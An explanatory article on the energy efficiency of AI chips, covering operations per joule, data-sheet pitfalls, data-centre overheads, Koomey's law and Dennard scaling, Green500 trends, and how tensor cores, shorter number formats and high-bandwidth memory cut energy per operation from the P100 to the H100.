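# The energy efficiency of AI chips and what it means for the growth of AI compute

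## Energy per operation and why it matters for AI

The energy efficiency of an AI chip is the number of calculations it performs per unit of electrical energy. For computers in general, that number doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s to about 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law, and it has grown more slowly since. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), training a leading language model now takes around 10²⁶ calculations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If chips stop becoming more efficient, every further increase in computing will need a matching increase in electricity. Some observers think efficiency gains have already stalled, since about 2024.

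### Operations, joules and watts

An operation here means one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computers store these numbers roughly as scientists write 6.02 × 10²³, with some digits and an exponent. Engineers call this format floating point, and the operation a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A neural network is mostly large grids of such numbers, called weights. To run one, a chip repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Ostrovsky calculates that if every person on Earth did one operation per second, a frontier training run would take about 400 million years.

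A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Chip makers give speed in operations per second (FLOP/s) and power in watts. When we divide speed by power, the seconds cancel:

(operations ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = operations ÷ joule

Operations per second per watt, the usual unit in trend studies, is the same as operations per joule. Its reciprocal is the energy per operation.

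NVIDIA's H100, which became the standard point of comparison for AI chips, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at a rated 700 watts. That is 1.4 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the same figure. At that rate, a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) is enough for about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 20 gigawatt-hours. Real runs use several times as much, because the 0.7 picojoules is calculated from the chip's rated specifications, assumes it runs at peak speed, and counts only the chip's own power.

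### Reading the data sheet

NVIDIA's H100 specifications list a 16-bit throughput of 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. The chip can skip multiplications by zero when half the weights are zero in a set pattern, and the listed figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Dense throughput counts only the operations done, and for the H100 it is half the listed figure, or about 989 trillion. Most large models don't have their zeros in the required pattern, so dense figures are the safer guide. Dividing 1,979 trillion by the chip's 700 watts gives an efficiency twice too high. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure can show a generation's worth of progress that didn't happen, or hide progress that did.

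Precision, the number of bits that represent each number, matters just as much. Much scientific work uses 64 bits, ordinary graphics uses 32, and AI uses 16, 8 or 4. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding, but also smaller multiplier circuits and less data to move. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16 and BF16. BF16 has fewer significant digits than FP16 but a wider range of exponents, and the H100 runs both at the same speed.

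| Format on the H100 | Dense operations per second | Operations per joule at 700 W | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 10 pJ |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.7 pJ |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 0.35 pJ |

Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the speed and halves the energy per operation. Going from 32 bits to 16 gives a much larger gain because it also moves the work from the chip's general-purpose circuits to its tensor cores, which do only matrix arithmetic. The dense 8-bit speed equals the sparse 16-bit speed, so the two are easy to confuse.

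Rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), is the heat that a chip's cooling system can remove continuously. It approximates the most a chip will draw over a sustained period, though brief peaks can exceed it, and it is a poor guide to what the chip draws on a given day. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compiled power readings from servers that each held eight H100s and were rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Across nine training workloads, no server averaged more than 76% of that rating. Even a stress test that pushed all the processors to their limits reached only 8.4 kilowatts, and an idle server drew 1.8. Estimates of training energy that used the rating instead of measurements were off by 27–37%.

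The spread is wider for single chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) ran image-recognition networks on the B200 and B300, two chips of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation. A B200 drew 97% of its rated power on a network made of a few large matrix multiplications. A B300 drew 36% on a network made of many small ones, because it sat idle between them. Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts is the product of rated chip power, the number of chips sold and an overhead factor of 2.5, so it is best read as the supply those chips could draw on. Their actual consumption is presumably a good deal lower.

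### From the chip to the building

That overhead factor exists because chips are less than half of the load. A server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network links and fans. The servers need switches between them, and the building needs cooling and loses some electricity in converting and distributing it. Epoch AI multiplies these layers for a data centre with NVIDIA's GB200 systems at peak operation:

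1.53 (chip to server) × 1.14 (server to all computing equipment) × 1.4 (equipment to facility) = 2.44

On this estimate the chips receive about 40% of the site's power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, estimates that an H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip and a large cluster around 1,500. The energy per operation therefore rises from 0.7 picojoules for the bare chip to 1.3 for the server and 1.5 for the cluster.

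The last factor in the multiplication is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no cooling and no losses. Published values differ because they cover different periods and facilities. Epoch AI's 1.4 is a peak value, which matters for how large a grid connection a site needs. For annual energy use, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.145 for American facilities serving AI in 2024, against 1.45 for all the country's data centres. PUE counts fans inside a server as computing equipment, so it leaves out their contribution to the real overhead.

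There isn't much left to gain from reducing cooling and electrical losses. Eliminating them at a site with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.145 would give a one-time energy saving of about 13%.

### Power, efficiency and utilisation

How much computing a supply of electricity supports follows from an identity:

computing rate = power × efficiency × utilisation

Power is the supply, in watts, that a site needs to run all its chips at their ratings. Efficiency is the peak number of operations per second for each watt of that supply, so it already includes the overheads above. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve. It is typically 30–40% for large training runs, according to EPRI, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

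For example, xAI's first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, had 100,000 H100s and a peak power capacity of about 150 megawatts. At 1,500 watts per chip, the efficiency is 0.66 trillion operations per joule, so the peak rate is about 10²⁰ operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the cluster would achieve 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and over 100 days, a common length for such runs, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. EPRI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, which used at least 100,000 of these chips, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶. The two figures are about as close as could be expected, since the utilisation and duration are guesses.

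Smith and colleagues use "utilisation" differently from EPRI. Their assumed 80% for training servers describes how busy a server is over a year, and they count active training as close to 100% even if the chips are running far below their theoretical peak. Their figure is suitable for estimating electricity use, but the identity needs EPRI's 30–40%.

Low utilisation also raises the energy used per operation. The most heavily loaded server in Newkirk and colleagues' data averaged 7.79 kilowatts. If its eight chips achieved 35% of their 16-bit peak, each operation used about 2.8 picojoules, or 3.2 with a PUE of 1.145. At the higher figure, 10²⁶ operations would take about 90 gigawatt-hours instead of 20.

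Computing is the product of power, hardware efficiency and utilisation, so their growth factors multiply. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power for training frontier models is doubling every year and that hardware efficiency is improving by roughly 40% a year. With steady utilisation, computing then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 a year, reaching about 170 times its starting level after five years. If efficiency stopped improving while power kept doubling, computing would reach only 32 times its starting level in that time. To sustain 2.8-fold annual growth without efficiency gains, the industry would have to multiply its power supply by 2.8 every year.

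EPRI does the same calculation in reverse, estimating the power developers need from the computation they want. Training computation grows about fourfold a year. Each year, training runs also last 1.26 times as long, which spreads the work over more days, and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient. So power must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27 a year, close to the 2.2 that Epoch AI observes. Nearly all of this growth comes from using more chips, since Epoch AI finds that power per chip rises by only a few percent a year.

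This arithmetic treats the factors as independent, and they probably aren't. EPRI points out that a more efficient chip might lead developers to train larger models instead of drawing less power, especially where power is the constraint. The identity still holds in that case, but it doesn't determine which term will adjust. Long-run growth has to come mostly from power and hardware efficiency, which have far more room to grow than the other terms. Utilisation cannot pass 100%, which is at most about 2.5 times the level in today's training runs, and PUE cannot fall below 1.

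### What "stalling" can mean

The claim that efficiency is stalling runs together three questions, and each can have its own answer.

One question is whether energy per operation is still falling at a fixed precision. Comparing 16-bit dense operations only with other 16-bit dense operations isolates progress in circuits and manufacturing. Epoch AI made this kind of comparison in 2024 and put Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, ahead of the H100's 1.4 trillion.

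Another question is whether the energy per operation is still falling at whatever precision developers use. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 halves the energy per operation on the same H100, without any improvement in the chip. Epoch AI separates these effects for speed. The raw number of operations per second rose by around 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains. Similarly, EPRI estimates that chips alone improve efficiency by 33% a year, then assumes that a switch to 8-bit training doubles efficiency once over five years, which raises the rate to 52%.

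Such gains depend on models staying accurate despite the rounding. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words), mostly in a 4-bit format. It was about as accurate as an 8-bit version on most tests, though a small gap in training loss opened towards the end. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters and found that some layers had to stay at higher precision for the model to recover its accuracy. Because training then mixes precisions, it saves less energy than the bit count implies. Further savings of this kind are also limited, since there are few bits left to remove.

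The energy needed to produce a token, classify an image or train a model to a given standard depends on the chip, but also on memory, software, the model's design and how busy the machines are. Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will be only about 20% utilised by 2030, because operators must provide for the busiest hours, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy server draws 76%, as in the heaviest training run that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, about half of these servers' electricity is used while they wait for work. Better scheduling could therefore cut the energy per answer substantially with the same chips. Vendors often quote useful output per unit of energy. NVIDIA advertises up to 50 times more output per megawatt for Blackwell than for the H100's generation on one particular model.

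A newer chip can also produce less useful output per joule than the one before it. Zand and colleagues found that with ResNet-50, a network that runs as many small steps, the B300 classified 7.6 images per joule and the older B200 classified 17.3. With ViT-Large, which relies on large matrix multiplications, the B300 classified 5.68 images per joule and the B200 5.11. The researchers could not determine whether the ResNet-50 result came from the overhead of launching each small step or from library code that NVIDIA had not yet tuned for the new chip. Either could improve without a change to the hardware.

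## 1946 to 2015: Koomey's measurements and the first slowdown

The longest record of how efficiently computers use electricity comes from Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford. In 2011 he published *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* with Stephen Berard, Marla Sanchez and Henry Wong. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years for six decades. At that rate, efficiency rises more than 80-fold in ten years.

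### Six decades of machines on one scale

The record starts with ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer from 1946, and runs through mainframes to the personal computers and laptops of the 2000s. Koomey and his co-authors compared the machines by how many computations each performs per kilowatt-hour at full output.

ENIAC shows how the ratio works. It performed a few hundred calculations per second and drew 150 kilowatts, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore’s Law* (2011). If we take "a few hundred" to be 300:

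300 × 3,600 = 1.08 million computations per hour

1.08 million ÷ 150 kilowatt-hours = 7,200 computations per kilowatt-hour

Each computation therefore used about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. In a 2016 article in Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chip maker AMD, wrote that efficiency improved more than ten-billion-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000. Ten billion times ENIAC's efficiency is about 20 million computations per joule. A desktop computer that performed a billion computations per second on 50 watts would have had that efficiency, and those figures are reasonable for a good machine in 2000.

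Power and speed are both uncertain, and Koomey and Naffziger describe them as "measurements or estimates". For many old machines, the only surviving power figure is the maker's rating. Speed is harder to establish because no single program runs on ENIAC, a mainframe and a laptop. The economist William Nordhaus and others had already tried to convert the speeds of very different machines into a common unit, for example by weighting their addition and multiplication times. Any such conversion involves some judgement. ENIAC added ten-digit decimal numbers, and it isn't obvious how many modern instructions one of those additions is equivalent to.

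Even a large error in the estimate for ENIAC would have little effect on the doubling time over such a long period. A doubling time of 1.57 years gives about 40 doublings between 1946 and 2009. If the ENIAC estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the total would change by about 3.3 doublings. A line drawn between the two end points would then give a doubling time of about 1.45 or 1.7 years, close to the published figure.

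The method is much weaker at detecting a change of pace. If efficiency had doubled every 2.6 years from 2000 to 2009, instead of every 1.57, it would have risen 11-fold instead of 53-fold. These differ by less than a factor of five, so on a chart that spans more than ten orders of magnitude, a straight line through all the points would still look like a good fit. The sample also changes over time, from room-sized machines to laptops, so part of the measured trend comes from changes in the kinds of computer people bought. The ratio describes computers only at full output, though Koomey called most computers "terribly underutilized".

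### What happens when a transistor shrinks

Koomey attributed the trend to the fact that the same engineering makes computers both faster and more efficient. Smaller components have less capacitance, and signals travel shorter distances between them. He pointed out that efficiency was already doubling at this pace before computers used transistors, and took this as a sign that the trend applied to any technology that switches with electrons.

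In a modern chip the main cost is charging and discharging wires and transistor gates, which behave like tiny capacitors. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes CV² joules from the power supply. Half of that turns into heat on the way in, and the other half turns into heat when the capacitor discharges. A chip's dynamic power, the power it spends on switching, is therefore approximately

P ≈ αCV²f

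Here C is the chip's total capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency in cycles per second, and α is the activity factor, the share of the capacitance that charges and discharges in an average cycle. Dividing power by f gives the energy per cycle, αCV². This does not depend on f, so a faster clock does not in itself reduce the energy per operation. Energy per operation falls when capacitance or voltage falls, or when designers get more useful work out of each cycle. Voltage has the largest effect because it is squared.

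In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor so that all of these quantities improve together. Their method, known as Dennard scaling, reduces every dimension and the voltage by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. A typical chip generation multiplied lengths by 0.7.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
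| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | Plate area falls to 0.49, but the insulator is only 0.7 times as thick |
| Voltage | 0.7 | Keeps the electric field constant |
| Frequency | 1.43 | Electrons cross a shorter channel in 0.7 of the time |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.7 × 0.7² |

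So each generation could put twice as many transistors on the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat. The energy per switch fell by almost a factor of three. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years if a generation takes two years, and every 1.9 years if it takes three. Koomey's figure of 1.57 years falls between the two.

The match is partly coincidental. The industry kept 5 volts as its standard supply for most of the 1980s, so chips of that decade gained less efficiency from lower voltage than Dennard's rule predicts. Clock speeds often rose by more than the rule's factor of 1.4 per generation. The rule also doesn't apply to vacuum tubes.

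### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below that level it still leaks a small current. At room temperature, this leakage rises tenfold for every 80 to 100 millivolts the threshold drops in ordinary chips, and for every 60 millivolts in an ideal transistor. Dennard's recipe requires the threshold to shrink along with the supply voltage. Lowering it from 0.4 volts to 0.28, one generation's step, would raise each transistor's leakage roughly 20-fold.

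For decades, leakage was a negligible part of a chip's power use because threshold voltages were high. By the early 2000s, it was no longer negligible. A chip with hundreds of millions of transistors leaks power constantly, even in idle transistors.

Lowering the supply voltage while keeping the threshold fixed would have slowed chips down, because the current a transistor delivers depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, for example, cutting the supply from 1.0 volts to 0.7 shrinks that margin from 0.7 volts to 0.4. The insulating layer under the gate was another obstacle, because it was by then only a few atoms thick and electrons had begun to tunnel through it. Supply voltages settled near 1 volt and have come down only slowly since.

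With voltage fixed, capacitance still falls to 0.7 times its previous value each generation, so energy per switch falls to 0.7 instead of 0.34. If clock speeds kept rising by 1.43 times, power per transistor would stay the same while the transistor's area halved, and each generation would produce twice as much heat per unit of area. Chip makers could not cool that, so they stopped raising clock speeds in the mid-2000s, which is the usual date for the end of Dennard scaling. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, puts it at "2000 or so". The dates differ mostly because they mark different symptoms, since voltage was already falling more slowly than Dennard scaling required before clock speeds levelled off.

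### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey acknowledges that the 2011 paper did not look at the years after 2000 in detail. When he reanalyzed the same data, he found that efficiency at full output had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000. AMD later gave him its own figures for 2008 to 2016, which matched that slower trend almost exactly. These figures are stronger evidence than another fit to the old data would have been, although they come from one manufacturer. On SPECpower, a separate server benchmark, efficiency doubled every 2.9 years from 2009 to 2016.

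In Electronic Design, Koomey and Naffziger illustrate the difference with round numbers. Efficiency that doubles every year and a half improves 100-fold in a decade, while efficiency that doubles every two and a half years improves 16-fold. With the measured doubling times of 1.57 and 2.6 years, the gains are 83-fold and 14-fold. Either way, the gain over a decade at the new pace is about a sixth of the gain at the old one.

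If capacitance alone had improved, falling 30% with each two-year generation, efficiency would have doubled only about every four years. Efficiency improved faster than that, partly because small voltage reductions were still possible and partly because chip designs changed. Chip makers began to put several processor cores on a chip instead of one fast core. Two cores at half the clock speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and if the slower clock allows a voltage 20% lower, each operation takes 36% less energy. This helps only when the work divides evenly between cores, and the voltage can fall only so far before the transistors become too slow.

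### Efficiency in typical use

In April 2015 Koomey and Naffziger published an article in *IEEE Spectrum* that loosely answered the pessimism about chips. *Our article, “Efficiency's brief reprieve”* (Koomey, 2015) summarises their findings. Efficiency at full output had doubled every 2.7 years after 2000, and AMD's plans implied the same pace up to 2020. What they called typical-use efficiency was improving much faster. Its doubling time for 2008 to 2020 was about 1.5 years according to AMD's data and projections, roughly the old pace of Koomey's law.

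Typical use includes idle time, and most computers are idle nearly all the time. Koomey and Naffziger estimated from a standard battery-life test that notebooks run at full output 1–2% of the time. Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full output for 2% of the time and 5 watts for the rest. It averages 5.5 watts, of which only 0.6 watts goes to computing at full output. Cutting the idle draw to half a watt would lower the average to 1.1 watts, a fivefold gain with no change in the energy per operation.

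Nobody had agreed on how many computations a typical user performs in a year, so as a proxy Koomey and Naffziger divided an index of a computer's maximum speed by an index of its average electricity use. The efficiency of AMD's notebooks doubled on this measure every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. For the SPECpower servers, they divided peak speed by the power drawn at 10% load, a common level in company data centres, and also found a doubling every 1.7 years.

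This measure is generous because its numerator is the computer's top speed, which assumes that people keep their machines equally busy as they get faster. If someone buys a laptop twice as fast and uses it for the same email, the measure counts twice as much computing. The gains in battery life were real, but the authors acknowledged that they had a limit. Once idle power approaches zero, the remaining energy goes to computing at full output, where efficiency was improving only at the slower pace.

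AI chips gain little from lower idle power. A training chip that is busy 90% of the time and draws 20% of its busy power when idle uses only about 2% of its energy while idling, so even perfect sleep modes would save no more than that. Koomey and Naffziger write in a note to their Electronic Design article that large operators such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon keep their servers busier than ordinary companies do, and that the efficiency of those servers follows the slower trend for full output.

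Servers that answer users' requests have more to gain from cutting the electricity they use while waiting, which is about half of their total under Smith and colleagues' assumptions. But eliminating all of it would only double their efficiency, and that gain could not be repeated.

### Supercomputers since 2008

Supercomputers are a better guide to machines that run at full load. The TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest twice a year since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a very large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. A companion list, the Green500, ranks the same machines by Linpack operations per second per watt. Every machine runs the same kind of problem, so researchers don't have to convert between different kinds of computation as Koomey did.

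Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, used these lists to revisit Koomey's law for 2008 to 2023. They found that maximum efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, compared with 1.57 years in Koomey's original data, while performance doubled every 1.85 years. The University of Granada's press release, *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*, gives the sample as 9,682 computers from thirty lists. These must be list entries, with many machines counted several times, because a system usually stays on the list for more than a year.

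At these rates, performance rises about 42-fold over ten years and efficiency about 21-fold, so power use has to double, provided both trends describe similar machines. The power used for frontier AI training runs grows faster, doubling every year.

A doubling every 2.29 years is also somewhat faster than the 2.6 to 2.7 years that Koomey found after 2000. One likely reason is that supercomputers adopted graphics processors in this period, which do far more arithmetic per joule than ordinary processors. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, credit graphics processors and a growing interest in efficiency for a few years of faster progress after 2019. They report that the best Green500 score rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. That is a doubling about every two and a half years. They write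 that the lists showed no significant improvement after that.

Later editions support them. JEDI, a test system for a German supercomputer, ranked first in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024). KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked first in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025) and was still first in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026).

| Green500 list | Leader's efficiency (billion operations per second per watt) |
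|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 65.39 |
| November 2024 | 72.7 |
| November 2025 | 73.28 |
| June 2026 | 73.28 |

The top figure on the list rose by less than 1% from November 2024 to June 2026. If the trend found by Prieto and colleagues had continued, the top figure would have reached about 117.

Owners submit Green500 scores voluntarily, and Benhari and colleagues note that there is almost no independent checking. Small systems such as KAIROS, which draws only 46 kilowatts, have an advantage because efficiency tends to drop slightly as a machine grows. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives about 66 billion operations per second per watt, compared with its official score of 73, presumably because the official score comes from a separate run tuned to save power. For Capella, a larger system in Dresden, the same division gives 54, compared with an official 68.

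The biggest machines score lower. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian trade magazine, gives about 52 gigaflops per watt for LineShine, the Chinese system that now leads the TOP500, and about 61 for El Capitan, the American system in second place. LineShine draws 42 megawatts. Its score is rather good for a machine that uses no graphics processors.

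Efficiency at the top of the Green500 has probably levelled off more because of what people are buying than because of any limit on circuits. Eight of the ten leaders in June 2026 use NVIDIA's H100 or its GH200, which pairs a chip of the same generation with an ordinary processor, and the other two use AMD's MI300A. All of these were on the market by the end of 2023. Few newer machines are arriving to displace the leaders. The November 2026 edition of the main list had 27 new systems, by far the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). About 100 a year had been normal since 2020.

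Linpack's 64-bit arithmetic also makes it a poor test of chips designed for AI. At 73.28 billion operations per joule, KAIROS uses about 14 picojoules per operation, roughly 20 times the 0.7 picojoules of an H100 at its rated 16-bit speed. Some of that gap comes from the power used by the rest of the computer, but most of it comes from the number format. Makers of AI chips have focused on shorter formats, and a chip can improve a great deal in those without moving up the Green500.

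## 2016 to 2024: How specialised chips restarted the gains

In May 2016 Google announced the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip it had built only to run neural networks. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that the TPU ran them with 30 times the performance per watt of the graphics processors (GPUs) of the day and 80 times that of ordinary processors. Its transistors were no better than those in the other chips, so the gain came from how Google arranged them.

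Over the next eight years chip makers took this approach further. They got more arithmetic out of each instruction, used shorter number formats, moved to finer manufacturing processes and placed memory next to the processor. Between NVIDIA's P100 in 2016 and its H100 in 2022, the rated energy of a 16-bit operation fell 20-fold.

### One instruction for many multiplications

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and read the numbers from registers, the small stores beside its arithmetic circuits. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, estimated that these steps cost about 30 picojoules together. Bill Dally is NVIDIA's chief scientist, and the estimate comes from slides he presented to the US National Academies. The 16-bit multiply-add that follows takes only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy goes on preparation. (A multiply-add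 is one multiplication and one addition, and counts as two operations.)

The remedy is for one instruction to start many multiply-adds, which then share the 30 picojoules. NVIDIA's first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). If Dally's matrix instruction is this size, the energies are as follows.

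| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
| Four multiply-adds in a row | 4 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 9 pJ |
| Matrix instruction | 64 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The total energy per multiply-add falls 14-fold, although the arithmetic uses no less energy. Dally's figures are for a 45-nanometre process that was new around 2008, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values. His slide gives the overhead as 2,000% for the single multiply-add and 22% for the matrix instruction. This slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the 2,000% is relative to the arithmetic, while the 22% appears to be a share of the total.

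Google's TPU v2, the company's first chip for training, contains grids called systolic arrays, each with 128 by 128 cells that multiply and add. On each clock cycle, every cell passes numbers to its neighbour, so the chip can use a number in 128 multiplications after reading it from memory once. One grid performs 32,768 operations per cycle.

Sharing overhead in this way can save little more energy. Overhead is already only about 21% of the matrix instruction's total, so eliminating it would bring a one-time saving of that size.

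Specialisation was also risky, because designing and deploying a chip takes two to three years and AI methods might change in that time. In 2016, 61% of Google's neural-network work used multilayer perceptrons, an old, simple type of network. In 2026, 74% of it uses transformers, the design behind language models. Both types of network consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so the same kind of circuit could serve them.

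### Shorter numbers

Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes nine single-digit products, and two six-digit numbers take 36. Binary multiplication works the same way, so the size of a multiplier, and roughly the energy it uses, grows with the square of the number of digits. In a floating-point format, only the significant digits go through the multiplier, because the circuit adds the exponents. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, FP16 has 11 and BF16 has 8, which gives 576, 121 and 64 single-digit products. A BF16 multiplier is therefore about a ninth the size of a 32-bit one and about half the size of an FP16 one. Google introduced BF16 with TPU v2 after finding that a wide range of values matters more for neural networks than precision.

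A whole chip gains less from shorter numbers than the square law suggests. The energy needed to read and move a number is proportional to its length, and TPU v2 keeps its running totals in 32 bits even when it multiplies in 16. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bits usually doubles the speed of NVIDIA's tensor cores, while the square law alone would quadruple it.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared chips' speeds in shorter number formats with their speeds in the ordinary 32-bit format. On average, chips were about 8 times as fast with 16-bit tensor cores, 13 times with 8-bit integers and 18 times with 4-bit integers. Not every chip supports every format, so the averages cover different sets of chips, but they suggest that each halving of the number length adds less speed than the one before. Speed in the 32-bit format doubled every 2.3 years, so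 an eightfold jump equalled about seven years of ordinary progress. Part of that jump came from the matrix instructions, which arrived at the same time as the shorter formats.

### Finer manufacturing processes

Dally credits better manufacturing with only a 2.5- to 3-fold gain over the twelve years in which NVIDIA moved from a 28-nanometre to a 4-nanometre process. These process names no longer describe any physical dimension. If they did, and if voltage had dropped in proportion, as Dennard scaling requires, energy per switch would have fallen about 340-fold.

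Finer processes also save energy indirectly. They fit more multipliers into the same area, so a designer can run each one more slowly and at a lower voltage. Dally's slides describe a small experimental 5-nanometre NVIDIA chip that can run at any voltage from 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Each switch takes about a fifth as much energy at the lowest voltage as at the highest, because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. But the clock drops from 1,760 megahertz to 152, so the chip would need nearly 12 times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Commercial chips don't go nearly that far, since silicon is expensive.

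Making a chip larger does not make it more energy-efficient. If a designer doubles the area and uses it to run twice as many circuits at the same voltage and clock speed, operations per second and power both double, so the energy per operation stays the same.

### Memory next to the processor

Multipliers need a constant supply of numbers, which older GPUs kept in memory chips spread around a circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead stacks memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The connecting wires are much shorter, so they have less capacitance and take less energy to charge for each bit. There are also far more of them, which raises the transfer rate. The P100, NVIDIA's first GPU with HBM, could read 732 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 for the best of the previous generation. Google's switch from standard memory to HBM raised bandwidth 30-fold between the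 first TPU and TPU v2.

The energy that memory adds to each operation depends on how often a calculation accesses memory. An H100 running at full speed with its memory also fully busy does about 300 16-bit operations for each byte it reads. If reading a byte from HBM takes 30 picojoules, memory adds 0.1 picojoules to each operation. A program that does only 30 operations per byte would use 1 picojoule per operation on memory alone, more than the chip's rated total of 0.7.

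Programs have had to do more and more operations per byte fetched from memory to keep these chips busy, up from 29 on the P100. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per watt grew by 19% a year in NVIDIA's best chips, much more slowly than arithmetic per watt. Memory on the processor itself, which takes less energy to reach than HBM, has fallen further behind because its circuits have not shrunk as fast as multipliers have. Google's training chips had 32 megabytes of it each in 2017 and 128 in 2025, while their 16-bit speed rose 50-fold. Peak figures don't reflect this shortage, but it is one reason large training runs fall so far short of them.

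### From 14 picojoules to 0.7

In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the rated energy per trillion 16-bit operations for several generations of GPUs. The P100 uses 14.14 joules and the A100 uses 1.28. A joule per trillion operations is the same as a picojoule per operation, so these figures can go in one series with the H100's. The V100's figure can be calculated from its peak speed and its 300-watt power rating, which is the same as the P100's.

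| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit operations per second | Rated power | Energy per operation | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 trillion | 300 W | 14.1 pJ | |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 300 W | 2.4 pJ | 5.9× |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 400 W | 1.28 pJ | 1.9× |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | 700 W | 0.71 pJ | 1.8× |

The largest gain by far came in a single year, with the move from the P100 to the V100. The P100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with 16-bit circuits, but its ordinary cores did one multiply-add at a time, with the full overhead on each. The V100 added tensor cores and was almost six times as fast on the same power. The next two generations made smaller gains, each nearly doubling efficiency through finer manufacturing processes and larger matrix instructions. They also drew more power, so speed rose faster than efficiency. The H100, the second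 of these, is 47 times as fast as the P100 and 20 times as efficient.

Any growth rate calculated from this table depends heavily on the starting chip. Efficiency rose by 65% a year from the P100 to the H100, but by 28% a year from the V100 to the H100, a period only one year shorter.

### Why the published trends differ

Published estimates of the improvement in energy efficiency range from 26% to 72% a year. Some are for the growth in operations per joule and others for the fall in joules per operation, and the two percentages differ. If energy per operation falls by 31% in a year, efficiency rises by 45%, because 1 ÷ 0.69 is about 1.45. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers whole installations, and the other estimates are for chips. The table gives each estimate both ways.

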